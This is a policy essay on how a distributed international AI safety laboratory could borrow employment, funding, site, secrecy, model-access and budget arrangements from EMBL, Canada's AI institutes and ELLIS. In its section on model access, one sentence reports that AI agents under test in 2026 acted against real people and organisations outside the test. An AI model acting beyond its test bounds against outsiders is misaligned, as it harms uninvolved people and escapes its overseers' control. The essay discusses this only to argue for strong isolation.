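Governments have a network for comparing AI tests but no joint AI safety laboratory. If they founded one with several sites, they would have to borrow features from institutions that do other work. The table compares three such institutions on employment, money, research and sites.

| Question | EMBL | Canada's three institutes | ELLIS |
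|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers? | EMBL, at all six sites | Mostly universities | Universities and research institutes |
| Who pays, and for how long? | Member states, under five-year plans, with grants and donations on top | The federal government, provinces and companies; a chair's award lasts five years | Each unit's hosts and funders, who promise at least five years |
| Who chooses the research? | The director-general and group leaders, within a Programme that the council approves | Each institute sets priorities, and chairs choose their own projects | The researchers in each unit |
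| Who can open or close a site? | The council | No central body; each institute has its own board | The ELLIS board grants or ends membership, but the hosts decide whether the group survives |

A safety lab could combine features from different institutions, such as EMBL's employment rules and ELLIS's student exchanges, so it makes sense to judge each feature separately.

### One employer and five-year money

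Having a single employer would be most useful when a company offered the lab two weeks of access to an unreleased model. The director could bring together testers from three cities within days, whereas CIFAR or the ELLIS board could only ask professors to help. A common contract could also set the same confidentiality rules at every site.

A lab that required security clearance for every post could not recruit as widely as EMBL, where 631 of 1,990 people in 2025, almost a third, were nationals of non-member countries. The lab could require clearance only for staff who handle secret material, but then the director could no longer move everyone freely.

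EMBL's sites have shared one employer for half a century, so the arrangement clearly lasts. It is less certain that a shared employer makes the research more coherent, because EMBL does not count joint work between its sites. Institutes with separate employers can also cooperate closely, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when they used weekly meetings and shared code to sort out their conflicting mathematics scores.

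The evidence for five-year funding is better. In the ISED survey, 42% of Canadian chairs said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. They had an interest in saying so, but the programme's troubles in 2025, when nobody knew whether it would continue, also support the case for five-year funding.

A fixed plan could also prevent the lab from adjusting its budget. Under EMBL's treaty, the council can raise or lower the spending ceiling during a plan only by a unanimous vote. If a safety lab with the same rule needed twice as much computing in the third year, one government could block the increase. Its founders could avoid this by guaranteeing salaries for five years and putting the computing budget to a separate vote each year.

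### Sites beside something useful

EMBL opened sites in Hamburg and Grenoble to use machines that it could not move. A safety lab would need to choose each place for something that it could not get over a network connection, such as a group of researchers who will not leave, a building already approved for secret work, or engineers at an AI company. In London, the obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute, whose staff already test models before release.

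A distributed AI safety lab could check a proposed site by asking whether the scientists would still want it without the host government's subsidy. EMBL Barcelona might have had trouble passing this check, since much of its attraction was a building and a neighbour's equipment. The check would at least identify a site that had nothing to offer except the subsidy.

Local advantages can also disappear, and EMBL's Grenoble site already depends less on the synchrotron next door than it once did. An AI company's office can close much faster than a synchrotron, so a lab should avoid building a permanent site around one company. The lab would also have to protect its independence from AI companies, which Chatham House worries could capture a public lab.

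EMBL's history is strong evidence for putting a site beside a unique machine. There is less evidence for putting one beside a cluster of people, although Canada's success in building on existing university groups supports doing so.

### Choosing and training people

Selection by foreign reviewers is inexpensive and would carry over easily to posts in open research. It would work less well in a small field, where the reviewers may be a candidate's friends or rivals. For posts in secret research, reviewers might not be allowed to read the candidate's best work. The lab could ask foreign reviewers to judge the science and leave the security check to the authorities of the country where the candidate would work. ELLIS has shown that researchers will accept selection by foreign reviewers, but nobody has compared its choices with those of ordinary panels.

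Joint supervision would help a lab spread practical skills, since students who had learned how to score an agent's behaviour at one site could teach the method at another. But students need publications to find their next job, and a thesis on an unreleased model might go unpublished for years. The lab should therefore have its students work on models anyone can download and methods it can publish. The ELLIS exchanges are good evidence that a network can get students to move between countries, but not that the students do better research as a result.

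### Second jobs and time limits

Co-affiliation would help the lab attract people who want to keep a university post. In its 2020 position paper, ELLIS argued that such researchers would also need a position for life, even if their research budgets were temporary.

Ties to companies are harder for a safety lab to accept. In the ISED survey, 48% of chairs had worked with the private sector, and 19% said their research had led to new companies, 18 in total. Canada's economics ministry can count those companies as a success, but for a testing lab each could be a conflict of interest. ELLIS proposed taking a modest share in companies that its researchers founded, but a safety lab should not own part of a business whose models it may have to test.

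A workable rule would allow joint posts with universities but keep anyone paid by an AI developer away from rival companies' models. EMBL's treaty places invited outsiders under the director-general's authority while they work there, and a similar rule would be useful for people with a second employer. None of the three institutions regularly tests companies' products, so their experience provides little evidence of how well such rules would hold.

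EMBL's nine-year rule would suit research groups pursuing new ideas in alignment or interpretability. Scientists who left would take their skills to universities, regulators and companies, which might make AI safer elsewhere. They would also take what they knew about unreleased models, and could join a rival developer. The lab would need confidentiality terms that outlast the contract, and perhaps a waiting period before scientists could take certain jobs.

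Test engineers and security staff should be able to stay past any term limit, because they maintain tools that others rely on and know why last year's scores came out as they did. The evidence on term limits is also weak. EMBL has not compared limited and permanent posts, and the founders of ELLIS thought that permanent posts were necessary to compete with American offers.

### Reviewers who repeat the tests

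Both EMBL and ELLIS use outside reviewers, but neither publishes enough to show how often those reviewers find serious faults. A safety lab could ask its reviewers not only for an opinion but also to choose a few of its published results and have another site or a national institute repeat the tests. Japan and Australia repeated tests for two languages in the network's second exercise.

Repeat tests would reveal mistakes that a visiting committee might miss. They would be harder to run on a secret model, because the company might not let a second team use it. In that case, the lab could repeat the procedure on an open model, which would check the method but not the original result. The case for this kind of review rests more on the network's tests than on anything EMBL or ELLIS has done.

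### Computers in another city

A safety lab's staff can use computers in another city. Chatham House notes that chips and servers are modular, so an AI lab could grow in steps, much faster than a physics laboratory that has to complete a single huge machine such as an accelerator or a reactor.

The location of the computers therefore has little effect on where most researchers can work, but the law can still limit who logs in. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes new restrictions in late 2026 on selling advanced chips to data centres with Chinese users, and a ban on remote access. An international lab would have to check whether researchers at every site, including visitors, could legally use its computers.

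Distance also makes security harder. The ISED evaluation shows that the cybersecurity framework for Canada's shared AI computers was 1¾ years late. Canada has since planned a large supercomputer for researchers and industry, and a smaller secure facility for government and industry. A safety lab could divide its computing the same way, so that most researchers would use the open system from any site and only a few would need the secure one.

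### Models behind a locked door

Model access ties the lab to particular places more than computing does. Testers can send questions to a company's model from anywhere, but to change its internal workings or remove its safeguards, they may need a copy of the model or unusually extensive access to the company's machines. Chatham House warned in 2024 that designing some tests could require copying a model, which could harm the company's business and let the model spread before anyone had tested it properly.

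*Frontier AI Auditing* found that access still depended mostly on the developer's discretion in 2026. A safety lab would therefore have to negotiate how deep the access goes, how long it lasts, who may use it and what the lab may publish. A company would probably agree more readily if one trained team worked in one guarded building.

The lab could also send its staff to the company. This would avoid moving a valuable copy of the model, but the company would control the machines and could watch how the testers worked. A site near the main developers would make such visits easier but would not replace the lab's own building, where staff could compare several companies' models without revealing one company's secrets to another.

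Chatham House doubted that companies' voluntary promises would mean much without legal requirements. Governments could strengthen the lab's position with a treaty obliging member states to make developers on their territory give the lab access. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a lab founded by Canada and European countries could not compel them on its own.

The lab's own voting rules could also limit its access to models. EMBL's council must agree unanimously before the laboratory cooperates formally with an outside state or organisation. If a safety lab applied that rule to agreements with companies, a single member could block access to a model. A better starting point would be the rule on private gifts in EMBL's treaty, which requires approval from two-thirds of the states voting. Members could then examine a company's offer without each having a veto.

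In 2026 AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations outside the test, so a lab needs strong isolation even for models that nobody would bother to steal. Each additional secure facility is another place where the isolation could fail. Suppose each facility had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with one facility and about 45% with six. The real figures are unknown, and a single facility might receive more attacks, but a lab with six sites would still be unwise to keep a copy of every secret model at every site.

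### Findings that have to wait

EMBL's treaty requires the laboratory to make its results public but sets no deadline, so EMBL could probably delay a paper for a few months without breaking the rule. It could not withhold a result forever, which a safety lab might have to do if it discovered how to make a model give working instructions for a weapon.

The lab's founders would need to settle this before signing the treaty. At EMBL, an amendment requires every member's acceptance, so a lab that copied the clause and later regretted it could not change it if one government objected.

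The lab could publish its findings by default, with two exceptions. It could delay a finding, up to a fixed limit, while a company repaired a weakness, and it could withhold details that would help someone cause serious harm. A small group of security-cleared scientists from several countries should decide on long delays. If the company or the host government decided, either could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

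Secrecy would also weaken the ties between sites. EMBL's leaders visit one another's sites and hear about the research there, but a testing team could not describe an unreleased model to colleagues without permission. Researchers at the open sites might work for months on a problem that the testing team had already solved. The testing team could reduce this duplication by writing regular summaries of its methods without naming the model or the company.

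ELLIS wanted scientists to openly publish any publicly funded research they did with industry. That remains a good rule for work on open models, but if the lab applied it to all cooperation with companies, it would lose much of the access it needed.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a lab has 400 people and rents 4,000 AI chips all year. EMBL spent €358 million in 2025, or about €180,000 for each of its 1,990 people, including buildings and services. At the same rate, 400 people would cost about €72 million, or $83 million assuming a euro buys $1.15.

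Running 4,000 chips for a year takes 35 million chip-hours. That would cost about $70 million at $2 an hour, but rental prices are higher in late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists 28 November prices of $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's older H100 chip and $9.52 for the newer B200. Сизов quotes lower B200 prices from two market trackers, $6.62 from SemiAnalysis and $8.92 from Ornn.

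| Chip and price source | Price per hour | 4,000 chips for a year | Computing as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, EconoTimes | $2.95 | $103 million | 56% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $232 million | 74% |
| B200, Ornn | $8.92 | $313 million | 79% |
| B200, EconoTimes | $9.52 | $334 million | 80% |

EMBL spends 6% of its budget on equipment, although some of its computing costs may come under other headings. In the imaginary lab, computing takes more than half of the budget even with the cheapest chip. A government that wanted a visible return on its contribution might therefore care more about hosting the data centre than the researchers.

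The price can also change quickly. Ornn's figure for the B200 was $6.38 three months earlier, so the annual cost of 4,000 chips rose by $89 million in a quarter, an increase larger than the cost of all 400 people. Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, the rise was about $39 million. A lab would probably sign a longer contract instead of paying the daily rate, but it would still need protection against higher prices when the contract ended.

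EMBL's treaty expressed the laboratory's budget in units worth a fixed weight of gold, presumably so that the budget would not depend on one currency. Members of a safety lab could promise a fixed amount of computing instead of money. They would then carry the risk of a price rise, and finance ministries might refuse.

The lab could also save money by renting most of the chips only when new models arrived. With 1,000 chips all year and another 3,000 for eight weeks, it would use about 12.8 million chip-hours. At the SemiAnalysis price, that would cost $85 million instead of $232 million. But the lab might not find 3,000 secure chips at short notice, so this would work better for open models.

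Higher pay could shift the balance the other way. EMBL's average includes 232 doctoral students and many trainees, while Juijn and colleagues budgeted €500,000 per employee for their proposed laboratory. At that rate, the 400 people would cost $230 million, about as much as the B200s at the SemiAnalysis price.

The lab could do some of its tests by paying companies by the token for answers from their models, which staff can do from any site. Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. This kind of testing therefore became cheaper, while work on the lab's own copies of models, on rented chips, became more expensive.

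The administrative cost of extra sites looks small beside these sums. If a lab added three sites with five support staff each, the 15 posts would cost €2.7 million a year at EMBL's average, or just over $3 million. That is about 1% of the total budget with B200s at the SemiAnalysis price. Dividing a scarce group of testers would be a more serious drawback, which the table does not include.

### What would go where

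The imaginary lab could put 160 people at one guarded site and 80 at each of three open sites. Every team would then be large enough to cover a subject properly, and the most sensitive work would stay in one building. The table gives one possible division.

| Work | Where | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on unreleased models and research that needs secret copies | Guarded site | Head of testing |
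| Alignment and interpretability research on open models | Open sites | Group leaders |
| Test questions in different languages, and human scoring | Open sites and national institutes | Head of testing, with local experts |
| Repeat tests on open models | A site that did not run the first test | Outside reviewers choose the sample |
| Doctoral training | Open sites and universities | Supervisors at two sites |
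| Main computing system | Wherever power and connections are good | Director-general |

The guarded site should have its own computers, even though they would sometimes stand idle. If 1,000 B200s were unused for half the year, the lab would waste about $29 million at the SemiAnalysis price. It could reduce the loss by using them for its own open research between tests, but only if staff could wipe and check the machines reliably each time.

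The director-general should allocate computing time on both systems under rules that the members approve before anyone orders hardware. The rules might reserve half the time for tests, award 40% to research groups after review by outside scientists, and keep 10% for emergencies. The exact shares matter less than having someone, as Canada did not, with the authority to decide when two sites want the same chips.

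A council of member states should decide whether to open or close a site, after advice from outside reviewers. EMBL's treaty requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting to open a site. It has no specific rule for closing one, so the treaty's default of a simple majority seems to apply. If all 29 members voted, opening a site would take 20 votes and closing it only 15. A safety lab should require two-thirds for both, so that a small change in the council could not undo a long-term investment.

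The lab should also plan for staff whose site closes. Each open site could have a ten-year term, renewable by the council after a review, with a promise that permanent employees could move to another site if theirs closed. The guarded site would need a stronger guarantee because it could not move quickly. EMBL's treaty names Heidelberg as its headquarters, so moving the headquarters would require every member's consent. A similar clause would reassure companies, but it would also give the host state considerable power over the lab. The agreement with that state should therefore specify who may enter the building and what happens to the models if the state leaves.

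### When one site would be better

One argument for a single site is that testers are scarce. In a lab of 100 people, perhaps 30 would be experts in dangerous AI abilities. If they worked in one place, they could see one another's mistakes, agree on how hard to push a model, and respond on the day a company offered access. The network's pilot shows how easily separate teams can get different results from the same test. A single site would also provide the "visible focal point" Hoos wanted.

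Visits can provide many of the benefits of distribution. EMBL received 823 scientific visitors in 2025, and its sabbatical scheme has paid for 15 long stays by senior scientists since 2023. A single-site lab could bring in specialists in law, languages or biology in the same way. It would also have to make moving there easier. ELLIS recommended housing, childcare and international schools at each of its planned sites, and these would be simpler to provide in one city than in four.

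A single site would be better if the lab had fewer than about 100 people, spent most of its time on secret models, and could persuade enough researchers to move. The host country would also have to admit staff from all the member states, since the lab would be international only in its funding if many of them were refused clearance. The threshold of 100 is a judgement, as nobody has compared AI safety labs of different sizes.

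### When a loose network would be better

A loose network could start much sooner because researchers would keep their jobs, governments could pay their own teams, and nobody would have to ratify a treaty. Much alignment and interpretability research can use open models, and the field may need many different ideas more than a single plan. In the ISED evaluation, recipients of CIFAR's catalyst grants praised the quick approval and light paperwork. A safety network could fund new partnerships the same way within months.

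A distributed lab would also survive political trouble better. If one government withdrew, the others could continue with their own researchers, whereas a treaty laboratory could lose its guarded site. Chatham House points out that some risks appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. Teams in many countries are more likely to notice those risks than a group in one secure building.

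A network would be the better choice if companies refused to give any new lab deep access, because a guarded site would then have little to do. It would also be better if governments could not agree on long-term funding, or if their main aim was to train more people and support unusual ideas. It would be a poor choice if governments had promised to test every leading model before release, because no coordinator could order independent professors to drop their own work.

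A single laboratory with several sites makes most sense when governments want both regular testing and broad research, can fund several hundred people, and cannot persuade enough of them to live in one city. The governments could build it in stages, starting with a network and adding the guarded site once a company has agreed to use it. ELLIS started as a network and never reached a treaty, so the governments should agree at the start on who will pay for the guarded site and which votes will create it.
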